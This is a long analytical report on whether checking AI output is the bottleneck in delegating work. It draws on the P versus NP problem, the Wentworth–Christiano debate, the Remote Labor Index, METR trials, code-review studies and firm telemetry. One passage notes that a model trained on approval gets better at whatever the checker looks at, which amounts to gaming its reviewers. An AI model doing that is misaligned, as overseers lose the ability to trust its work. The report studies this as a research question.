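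The logo and the formal proof rank most differently across the scales. A logo is like the look of a web page in that a client can reject fifty in a few minutes, but nobody has a program that reliably scores them. A formal proof can run to thousands of lines that are hard to read, but a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so a person only has to check that the theorem at the top is the one they wanted.

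The same piece of mathematics can fall into two categories. A specialist may need weeks to check an informal proof written in ordinary prose, but once somebody has translated it into Lean, a computer can do most of that work. How hard a task is to check therefore depends partly on the form in which you ask for the result, and if an AI can do the translating, asking for the checkable form takes little extra effort.

 

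Programs can check only part of each task in the middle column. Automatic tests can confirm that a payment system refunds the right amount, but not that the programmer thought of customers with two email addresses. For a literature review, a program can confirm that the cited papers exist and contain the quoted words, but somebody still has to read them to know whether the review describes them fairly, and search again to know what it left out. A program can compare the doses and dates in the medical summary with the patient's record, but only someone who knows the case can quickly tell if the summary omits an important finding.

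Human checking may become the main bottleneck in these partly checkable tasks. Training can remove the errors that a machine detects, such as invented references and crashing code, but readers also used those errors as signs to be careful. Without them, the work looks better and takes longer to judge.

### Whether checking is generally easier than making

Some mathematical problems are much easier to check than to solve. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, John Cook describes multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and internet security relies on this. His other examples include certain optimisation problems, where a powerful computer finds the best solution and produces evidence, called a certificate, that a phone can use to confirm that no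 better solution exists.

Computer scientists study the general question with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this number have a factor smaller than a million?" is in NP, and the factor is the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP. No one has proved whether the two classes are the same, but most researchers believe they differ. If they do, some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

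The P versus NP problem, which people sometimes cite as a reason to expect that AI output will be easy to check, supports that conclusion less than it seems to. If P and NP differ, then *some* problems are easier to check than to solve, but those problems could be common or rare in ordinary work. The theory also describes how running times grow on the hardest inputs, so it can't be used to predict whether a reviewer needs one hour or three.

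In code review, a reviewer looking for bugs is like the person factoring the number, not the person checking the factors. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the function has a bug, a single failing pair is a short certificate of it, and a computer can confirm the failure at once. In general, nobody knows of a short certificate showing that a program has no bugs. Cook makes the same point about equations, where one example shows that a solution exists but showing that none exists is usually harder. The programmer can help by supplying a proof that the code is correct, but then someone has to produce the proof and state exactly what "correct" means.

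The informal version of the question matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because many researchers hope to hand part of the alignment work to AI. Paul Christiano is optimistic about this. John Wentworth, who is not, described their disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano considers verifying solutions "easy" in some general sense, which is a stronger claim than the usual summary, "verification is easier than generation". If verification is easy in that sense, delegation basically works, whether to employees, companies or AIs. Wentworth says that his description isn't meant to pass for Christiano's own account. A reply under the post makes the more modest claim that for many tasks there is some way of delegating in which evaluating the result takes less work than producing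 a result of the same quality yourself.

Wentworth's counterexamples are household objects. Wentworth expects that anyone who researches a random one in depth, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or a carpet, will usually find a flaw that the buyer hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice, manufacturers have no reason to fix it. Wentworth and Christiano had argued at length about one case, portable air conditioners with a single hose. These blow indoor air out through the hose, so warm outside air leaks in to replace it. The owner feels a cold breeze and may never find out how much of the cooling is lost. Wentworth expects alignment research by AI to fail in the same way, because the people commissioning it don't know what to look for.

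One commenter questions what "bad" means here, arguing that anyone could improve almost any product with enough research, but a buyer only wants something that makes life better and doesn't need every possible improvement. The commenter also reports the opposite experience with popular products, which on closer inspection often contain clever ideas that a buyer would never have thought of. In another reply, a commenter says that a good reviewer who can't follow some code will ask for an explanation, so the dangerous cases are those where the reviewer is confident but wrong. The commenter believes these are rare with good reviewers, but gives no data.

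Much of this disagreement disappears once you separate how much effort a check takes from what it catches. Looking over an air conditioner in a shop takes five minutes, far less than building one, but it will miss a leak. Christiano's side can be right that buyers get good value for little effort, while Wentworth is right that they miss flaws worth fixing. They still disagree about how much the missed flaws matter. They matter very little for a keyboard but may matter a great deal for a payment system or an alignment method. In those cases the maker's incentives matter too, since anyone paid for approval, or any model trained on it, gets better at whatever the checker looks at. Wentworth's evidence is thin, however. He doesn't count how many household objects turned out badly, and a commenter concedes that a proper test would need expensive research into many different products.

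The comments also contain the best list of reasons why P and NP don't settle the matter. One commenter argues that most real problems aren't in NP. Choosing the best fridge for your own long-term values isn't, because nobody can write a program that recognises the right answer, even with unlimited computing power. Someone who reads a biology paper may know exactly what would make its result true, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to tell whether it is. A customer who receives a large chunk of code from a contractor could in principle verify it formally, but stating the requirements precisely may be as much work as writing the code. Another commenter objects that this stretches the word "problem", because complexity theory only covers questions already stated exactly. That seems right, and it means the theory doesn't cover the step where people decide what they want.

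A short exchange there also explains why reading code can be harder than writing it. You can write code using only techniques you understand well, but when you check someone else's, you have to deal with whatever they chose. An AI makes this worse because it knows so many libraries and tricks, unless the user tells it to keep to familiar ones.

### Using the schemes to forecast progress

Wei's and Karpathy's schemes are also forecasts. Wei predicted that within the next few years AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties. AI has since settled a series of famous open problems in mathematics, which fits both forecasts. Wei's original evidence was that AI had solved most popular benchmarks and that nearly all of them are easy to verify. But Wei also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks tend not to become popular. If so, popular benchmarks can't show how well AI does hard-to-verify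 work, because they include very little of it.

Factoring is an awkward case for the law. It has the first four of Wei's properties, but nobody has factored a product of two random 1,000-digit primes. It lacks the fifth, because a nearly right guess earns no partial credit and gives no hint of where to look next. Wei's version also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". People usually don't know whether an open problem is solvable until somebody solves it, so a failure to solve one can always be explained by saying that it wasn't solvable.

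If checking is the limit, companies should also use AI most where its output is easy to check. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* reports that the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu find this pattern in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They say adoption has clustered where people can check results quickly, and name summaries, images and code. Images fit the pattern, but summaries fit less well, because checking one properly means reading the original, which the user wanted to avoid. People may be adopting AI where output is quick to accept, even if checking it properly would be slow.

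Karpathy amended his forecast in 2026. At the Sequoia event he gave examples of models failing at questions with obvious answers, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Leading models that could reorganise a 100,000-line program might still recommend walking, although the car has to be there. This answer is easy to check, so verifiability alone can't explain the failure. In the talk, Karpathy said that what matters is whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. The AI-written summary he posted with the transcript gives a rough formula, in which a model's skill at a task depends on verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. In a post of his own, Karpathy (2026) wrote that expected revenue determines what the leading companies put into their training data, and added that he was "Still not 100% satisfied with this".

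The amendment makes the theory more believable but harder to test. Its factors overlap, since companies give attention and data to a task largely because it is worth money. Outsiders also can't see how much attention a task got, so if a model is unexpectedly good at something, people can always suppose that its makers trained it for that. Karpathy also said in the talk that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, for instance by having a panel of language models judge writing. If so, companies partly create verifiability by spending money, and the line between fast and slow tasks can move.

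### The Remote Labor Index

The best available test of these forecasts uses work that people have to judge. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, product design, game development, animation and data analysis. The professionals who did the original work reported spending a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its result with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it.

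Mazeika and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not score the work automatically. They had also tried detailed checklists and found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Because the projects lacked an automatic reward and many were creative, AI should have lagged on them according to Karpathy's forecast.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects, but scores then rose quickly. A 2026 update, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reported 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement reported 41.3% for that model, or about 99 projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

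This rules out the strongest reading of the forecast, that AI can't get good at work without an automatic score, but not the weaker reading, that such work lags. Murray cites a rise from 4.4% to 71.7% in one year on SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to grade fixes to real software bugs. The odds of success (successes per failure) rose about 55-fold in that year, compared with 27-fold in 13 months on the Remote Labor Index. The essay put code among the fast tasks and creative work among the slow ones, so one might expect a larger gap. The comparison is rough, because the two rises happened at different times with different models, and freelance projects are much longer than bug fixes.

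The rise has several possible explanations that are consistent with the theory. Parts of a project have automatic checks, such as whether a file opens or a video has the right length. Skills from coding may carry over, since an agent can write a program that builds a 3D model. Companies can also train models on human verdicts, or on those of an AI judge that imitates them. The Center for AI Safety says that better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, contributed to its 2026 results. Karpathy's amendment also applies, since AI companies had a reason to care about the benchmark once it existed. The overall score can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know whether data analysis, where a program can check a lot, improved faster than design, where it can check little.

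The benchmark's choice of projects makes the test even less clear. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to a client. They also left out search-engine optimisation, because evaluators would have to wait for the results. Both kinds of work are hard to check and hard to practise. Back-end programming, which produces the parts of a website that users don't see, was excluded because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web browser, although automatic tests can check much of it. So the index mostly covers work whose quality a person can see or hear within a limited time. In the table above, it belongs closer to the logo than to the research agenda, and a rising score is weak evidence of progress on tasks that take months to judge.

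Even for visible work, it isn't clear how well the judges agree. Mazeika and colleagues report agreement above 94%, but nearly every project failed at the time. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 41.3%, random judges would agree only 52% of the time, so agreement measured on the newer models would be much more informative.

The rise changes how long clients can usefully spend checking. Suppose a client always spots bad work and has a professional redo it from scratch. By the delegation formula, trying an agent first on an 11.5-hour project saves time at a 2.5% success rate only if the check takes less than 17 minutes. At 41.3%, the check can take up to 4.75 hours. But the evaluators could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version, much like Wei's answer key. A client who hires an agent instead of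 a professional has only the brief, and may take longer to reach the same verdict or may miss flaws that a comparison would reveal.

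## Experiments and timed studies of checking

A client deciding whether to try an agent needs to know how long checking its work will take, and the delegation formula depends on the same number. Some researchers have randomly assigned when people may use AI and compared how long the work took. Others have recorded people at work and reviewed the recordings minute by minute, and the best-known study used both methods.

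### A randomised trial with experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 16 programmers who took part and completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects. The projects had 1.1 million lines of code on average, and the programmers had contributed to them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

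Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, mostly small enough to finish within two hours, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. On 136 tasks they could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 they had to work without generative AI.

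The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, which makes the result easier to interpret than most. A programmer who uses AI to write longer code, or to split one change into three, looks more productive when measured by lines of code or pull requests, but neither practice shortens the time a fixed task takes.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from a 2% to a 39% increase. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% before they started, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

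The developers logged their own time, but on the tasks with screen recordings, their logs show nearly the same slowdown as the lengths of the recordings, 24% compared with 25%. The developers apparently knew how long they had worked but misjudged how long the same task would have taken without AI. Unfinished tasks don't explain the slowdown, because there were only 13, seven without AI and six with it.

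It is less clear why people kept using a tool that slowed them down. After the study, 69% went on using Cursor. Some said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. People may have accepted slower work because it was easier, which would be reasonable if reading a draft is less tiring than writing one.

The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers already knew how to do, and they found AI more useful on unfamiliar ones. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change) thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. The delegation formula may explain this. If a reviewer catches every error, delegating saves time only when prompting, waiting and checking together take less than q × H, where q is the chance that the draft is right and H is the time the task takes by hand. Developers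 accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations. If 44% is used as a rough value for q, a task that an expert can do by hand in 60 minutes leaves only 26 minutes for prompting, waiting and checking, while a task that would take 180 minutes leaves 79. The real margins will differ, since a generation is often only part of a task and unfamiliar code also takes longer to check.

Experience with the tool may also matter, but the trial had too few people to tell. Becker and colleagues first reported that the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. A second developer, whom AI had slowed down, then corrected their own answer to say they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. When both developers are counted, the apparent speedup of about 25% falls to roughly zero.

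### Where the developers' time went

At an acceptance rate of 44%, developers went through about 2.3 generations for each one they kept. When they rejected one, they either tried another prompt or gave up and did the work themselves. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw everything away and wrote the solution by hand.

Developers also had to work on the code they accepted. Three-quarters said they read every line, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often made major changes. The acceptance rate therefore overstates how often the code was right.

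To find out how much time this took, METR had people label what the developer was doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, using 27 categories and timing each activity to within about ten seconds. METR then dropped recordings that were badly broken, showed forbidden use of AI, or differed from the developer's time log by more than 20%. That left 84 hours of recordings from 74 tasks.

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and they were idle slightly more. Becker and colleagues estimated that, on the 44 recorded tasks that allowed AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it.

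Nine per cent seems low for people who mostly said they read every line. One reason is that the labellers defined checking narrowly. They had one label for reading what the AI had generated and another for tidying it up. They counted running tests on AI code as testing, going through the rest of the program to see what the new code might break as reading code, and staring at the screen as "thinking". All three can be part of checking, but the labellers couldn't tell from a screen recording what a developer was thinking about. Karpathy describes programming as mostly staring, pacing and thinking through edge cases, and very little of that would have been included in the 9%.

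The choice of recordings may also have lowered the figure. Labellers started with the shortest ones, and developers often didn't record small changes they made after a colleague's review. In about one in six of the recorded tasks that allowed AI, the developer never prompted a model. But the 9% also includes tidying, some of which is editing that a strict definition of checking would leave out.

METR timed only the developer who made each change, not the colleague who usually reviewed it before it went into the project. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on corrections when they were allowed AI and nine minutes when they weren't, a difference that could easily be chance. With AI allowed, they also wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast the work would take. That could be chance too, but if the increase is real, reviewers had about 50% more code to read, and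 the 19% figure doesn't include their reading time.

### An earlier study in which programmers labelled their own work

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, gave 21 people at a large organisation a small programming task that took up to about 20 minutes, usually in Python. The participants used the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code whenever the programmer stops typing. Right afterwards, while they could still say what they had been thinking, each participant watched a recording of their session and labelled it piece by piece.

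There were twelve labels. Seven described things programmers do anyway:

- writing new code
- editing their own code
- thinking about what to write next
- testing
- writing documentation
- looking up documentation
- not thinking about the code at all

The other five were specific to Copilot. They were writing a prompt, waiting for a suggestion, verifying one, editing one, and "deferring thought", which means accepting a suggestion and intending to check it later.

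Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14%. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and all five Copilot activities took 51.5%. Sessions lasted about 12 minutes, so verification took a little under three minutes, although people varied a great deal.

The study also shows that a simple measurement can easily miss checking done after a programmer accepts a suggestion. When programmers put off checking a suggestion, they seem to have spent an average of 3.3 seconds on it if the timing ends at acceptance, but 15.2 seconds if it includes the checking they did afterwards. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that people are putting off the checking.

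These percentages don't carry over to today's agents. In 2022 Copilot offered a few lines at a time, often when nobody had asked for them, and programmers accepted about a third. The tasks were short exercises chosen by the researchers, and nobody did them without Copilot, so the study doesn't show whether verification made people slower or faster overall. If somebody read a suggestion and then started typing within the same stretch of the recording, the whole stretch counted as typing, so the 22.4% is probably a little low even for 2022.

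### Whether reviewing explains the slowdown

Developers in METR's trial took an average of 119 minutes with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes by hand. If the labelled recordings are typical of the whole trial, they spent about 11 of those minutes reviewing and cleaning up AI output and five waiting for it. Without the reviewing and cleaning, the task would still have taken 108 minutes, and without the waiting as well, it would have taken a little over 103.

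Reviewing in METR's narrow sense was therefore a large part of the added time, but it can't have been all of it. Something else must have added more than those last three minutes, because it also had to offset the time AI saved the developers on writing and searching. Prompting and idle time are the obvious candidates. The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter article on the trial, *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, adds "IDE overhead", the time spent operating the code editor itself.

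A broader definition of checking could change the answer. Checking would match the whole 19-minute slowdown if it took up 16% of the time spent with AI. For that, the developers would have to have done another seven percentage points of checking under labels such as "testing", "thinking" and "idle". If METR's developers had checked and edited as much as the programmers in the Copilot study, they would have spent 41 minutes on it. But programmers also test and reread their own code, so only the extra checking can explain a slowdown. The Pragmatic Engineer notes that people with AI spent less time on testing, which reduces that extra amount.

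The question is even harder to answer because the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The reviewing time that METR labelled is several times larger than the whole slowdown if the true figure is 2%, but accounts for about a third of it if the figure is 39%.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have overused it. They knew their projects very well, and those projects were large and complicated. The AI's output was often unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it. The researchers warn that the evidence for any single cause is weak.

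Several of these causes produce failed drafts. A failed draft takes time to request, wait for, read and replace, and only the reading is checking. This fits Karpathy's complaint in October 2025, that agents kept giving him code he had to reject, better than his argument in June that even good code takes long to read. If failed drafts caused most of the slowdown, better models should remove most of it, but if reading was the main cause, developers should still gain little from better models unless they also read less.

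### METR's second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and for them AI now reduced the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

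METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no time saved.

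Lower pay probably made this worse, since METR now paid $50 an hour. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of these. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20%, but it deliberately uses assumptions that raise the estimate and does not present the result as a best guess. Reanalysis also can't recover the times for tasks that nobody submitted.

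Coding agents also made tasks harder to time, because developers often did something else while an agent was running and then found it hard to say how long the task had taken. If you spend 10 minutes writing a request, the agent works for 40 minutes and you review the result for 20, the task takes 70 minutes of elapsed time but only 30 minutes of your attention. The bottleneck claim is about attention. A trial that measures elapsed time will miss much of the benefit of agents and can't show how many of them one person can supervise.

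METR doesn't break down how developers spent their time in the second trial. A breakdown would be interesting because checking can take up a larger share of the work even when the work gets faster. If a task takes 82 minutes instead of 119 and reviewing still takes 11, reviewing's share rises from 9% to 13%.

METR plans to try other designs. It could pay more for shorter and more intensive experiments, or let some people use AI for everything and others for nothing. It could also give everybody the same fixed tasks. That would prevent developers from holding tasks back, but it would lose a main strength of the first trial, in which developers did their own work.

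Another approach is to estimate time savings from transcripts of agents at work. METR (2026) tested this by having a language model estimate how long a person would have needed for the same work. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of human estimates, though the test covered only 34 samples. With errors that large, a 19% effect can't be detected on any single task. The errors could average out over thousands of tasks, but only if the model's estimates aren't consistently too high or too low.

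### Reviewing code that an AI wrote, or seems to have written

AI-written code could take longer to review because the code is different or because reviewers treat it differently. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, studied the second possibility by using an eye tracker to record where reviewers looked and for how long. Their 32 participants, from 20 software organisations, each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. Humans had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed, but some passages carried a label attributing them to CodeForgeAI, a made-up AI tool. Other participants saw each of these passages without the label.

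The label made people look at the code for longer. They spent an extra five seconds (about a third more time) on a six-line passage and an extra 15 seconds (60% more) on a more complicated 25-line one. The label made no real difference on very simple passages. Participants' eyes moved in jumps of the same length with or without the label, which the researchers take as a sign that it didn't make people read the code more thoroughly.

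So part of the effort of reviewing AI code may come from what reviewers expect of it, and would remain even if the code were as good as a person's. Another possible explanation is that the label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, which the unlabelled version lacked. Some participants looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether the code did what the prompt asked. This is a sensible way to check, and people might do it just as much for a human's code if it came with a one-line description.

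Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found, so we don't know whether the extra seconds helped them find more.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to find and repair 12 bugs in Java code from Copilot, and told half of them that an AI had written it. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the other group 44.6%, but the informed group also reported a higher mental workload. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 never realised that the code came from an AI. With 14 people in each group, the difference is barely statistically significant, but it suggests that knowing that an AI wrote the code can make checking more effective but also more demanding.

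These success rates are also a rough measure of d, the share of errors a checker catches. In the earlier worked example, where d was 90% and a missed error wasted 1,000 minutes, delegating and checking took an expected 63 minutes, against 100 by hand. If the checker catches only 57.7% of errors, delegating and checking takes an expected 121 minutes, longer than doing the work by hand. Experienced programmers with more than 20 minutes per program would presumably do better than these students, and some of the students may have noticed bugs they couldn't fix. But the students had an advantage over an ordinary reviewer, because the researchers had asked them to look for errors.

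Khojah and colleagues used only human-written code, and Tang and colleagues used only AI-written code. A direct comparison would time the same reviewers on real examples of both, written for the same tasks, and count the errors they miss. Other 2026 work offers indirect evidence but didn't time reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers ranked running the code higher on the list of what takes up their time when an AI had written it. If those reviewers are right, counting only the minutes people spend reading AI code misses a growing part of the checking, as METR's 9% figure may have done.

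### Professional work outside programming

OpenAI's *GDPval* reports averages of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, but the two figures come from different methods. Professionals from 44 occupations estimated how long their tasks would take, and others in the same occupation checked the estimates. OpenAI's software recorded the review times, using how long graders took the first time they saw a task.

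The 109-minute figure is probably too high for somebody checking a draft for their own use. Graders had to compare at least two pieces of work without knowing who had made them, and justify their ranking in detail. They also had to understand the task first, whereas a person who writes a request already knows what it is about. But graders don't have to answer for the result, and somebody who will sign the document may want to check it more carefully. Even with reviews this long, two graders agreed only 71% of the time.

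Reviewing and redoing work reduces the savings in money as well as time. GPT-5 seemed 474 times cheaper than a professional before those costs were counted, but was only 1.18 times cheaper once they were included. A review takes an average of $86 of a professional's time, for work that would cost $361 by hand.

That figure and the 1.12 speedup both count usable drafts as failures if they didn't beat the professional's. The experts who looked again at the losing drafts rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If we apply this share to all 61% of drafts that didn't win, about 18% of GPT-5's drafts were unusable. Putting that into the delegation formula, still with a reviewer who catches every bad draft, gives a speedup of 2.2:

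| Share of drafts redone by hand | Waiting and review (minutes) | Redoing (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Speedup | Review as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (every draft that didn't win) | 113.5 | 246 | 360 | 1.12 | 30% |
| 18% (only unusable drafts) | 113.5 | 71 | 185 | 2.2 | 59% |
| None | 113.5 | 0 | 113.5 | 3.6 | 96% |

Under the strictest standard, most of the time goes into redoing failed drafts, so a better model would help a lot. When 18% of drafts fail, review takes more than half the time. Karpathy's checking bottleneck therefore becomes more visible as models improve, even if checking takes no longer than before. METR's developer trial may have come too early to show this clearly, because so many of the drafts failed.

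The formula also assumes that a professional either uses a draft as is or starts over, although many drafts need only repairs. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same 220 tasks but separately records experts' time with and without AI. The time with AI includes prompting, monitoring, review and correction, so records like these can replace the assumption with a measurement.

The time saved also depends on how many bad drafts the reviewer misses. Suppose 18% of drafts are unusable and the reviewer catches 90% of them. Delegating then saves time unless each missed draft leads to more than about 213 hours of lost work on average. If the reviewer catches only 70%, the limit falls to about 76 hours. Most bad spreadsheets or slide decks waste far less time than that. But the experts rated roughly 3% of the losing drafts as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that could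 cause physical harm. In jobs where such errors are possible, the loss from one missed draft can exceed what delegation saves over hundreds of tasks.

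## Company records and developer surveys

A trial can time one developer on one task, but in a working team the finished change then waits for a colleague who has other changes to review and their own code to write. GitHub and similar services record when somebody opened, commented on, approved and merged each pull request. These records cover many more people than any trial, but they don't show whether a reviewer spent the hour between two comments reading the code or doing something else. Researchers can ask developers in surveys, but the answers may be unreliable, since developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how much time AI saved them.

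### More code, and how much more software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), is the most careful study of such records. It uses data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same months at firms that hadn't, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes trends that affect all firms, but not the effects of other changes that coincide with adoption. If a new head of engineering buys coding agents and also tightens the review rules, the estimated effect of the agents will include the effect of the new rules. Chen and Stratton argue that the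 date of adoption depended a lot on how long security checks and legal approval took, which probably had little to do with how the firm was doing.

Firms that adopted coding agents wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, where teams list tasks and mark them done once the code is in use. They found no significant increase, and their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Issues could have become bigger, which would hide a real gain, so they also trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average prediction didn't change.

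A November version of the paper has less stark results. Its data cover 655 firms and run to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Lines of code now rise by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though the increase in resolved issues is only borderline statistically significant. So roughly a third of the percentage increase in code may reach users. October headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) fit the older version better. It isn't clear why the estimate went up, because the newer data include both five more months of better agents and a different set of firms.

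*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found an even larger gap, using data on more than 100,000 developers from public GitHub projects and internal Microsoft records. According to Quartz (2026), the latest tools led to 741% more lines of code but only 20% more software releases. The first figure mostly shows that lines of code are a poor measure of output, since an agent can easily write 1,000 where 100 would do.

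Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. If the two start out counting equally, the standard formula for this kind of estimate implies that unlimited AI effort with the same human effort would raise output by 26%. Amdahl's law is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5, which would allow output to double from the same even split. If the estimate is right, human effort limits output more than Amdahl's law alone implies.

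They also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't. This is weaker evidence about checking. People have limited time for apps, so usage might have stayed flat even if every new app had been flawless.

### Where the extra review time goes

In the November data, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once started. Another of the study's estimates suggests that AI-written code does not take far more effort to read, despite what these increases seem to show.

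If 35.7% more pull requests each took 58.5% more of a reviewer's time, review work would have risen by 115%. Chen and Stratton estimate that it rose by only 43.4%. The most likely explanation is that much of the time counted as "active" review is spent waiting for the author to answer a question or for the reviewer to return from a meeting. The 43.4% increase works out to only about 6% more work per pull request. This is a rough calculation from two uncertain estimates, but it suggests that reviewers are busier mainly because they have more pull requests to review.

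Coding work fell by 22.7% at the same time. If the combined time for coding and reviewing stayed the same, reviewing's share rose from about a third to about half. A third is well short of the "most of the time" in Karpathy's argument. At that share, making coding instant would speed up the work almost threefold. But these records count only colleagues' work as "reviewing". The staring and pacing Karpathy described happens before anybody opens a pull request, so it probably counts as coding.

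Reviewers also requested revisions nearly twice as often, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on the study. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports that pull requests didn't get longer, so length can't explain the increase. Either the drafts were worse or the reviewers became stricter, as some firms had ordered them to. An engineer told the economists that after outages caused by AI-generated code, their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all such code. This requirement lengthens the review queue even if the code is good.

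Hiring more reviewers may not shorten the review queue quickly, because in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew that part of the code. In one project, only one senior engineer could approve changes and looked at a junior colleague's work about once a week, so the time spent reading the code hardly affected how long the colleague waited.

Chen and Stratton also project that by 2031, software output will rise by 57.8% and then level off if review stays as slow as it is now, but will rise by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. The figures themselves deserve little trust, because they are five-year forecasts from a model fitted to a period of rapid change. Still, they suggest how much a company could gain from faster reviews, and Woodruff worries that managers will speed them up by approving more code unread. A company that tracks only time to approval couldn't tell whether reviews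 got faster for that reason or because the tools improved.

### Faros AI's telemetry and the DORA surveys

The most alarming figures come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and so profits if managers believe that AI has caused problems they need to measure. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over two years. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when the team used AI least with the two when it used AI most.

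| Change with AI | 718 firms, to March 2026 | 655 firms, to August 2026 | 22,000 developers (vendor data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% | +16.2% (merged, per developer) |
| Finished tasks | no significant change | +13.7% (borderline) | +33.7% (per developer) |
| Review time (definitions differ) | +49% | +56.1% | +199.6% |
| Comments per pull request | more | +38.6% | +25% |
| Bugs per developer | not available | no significant change | +54% |

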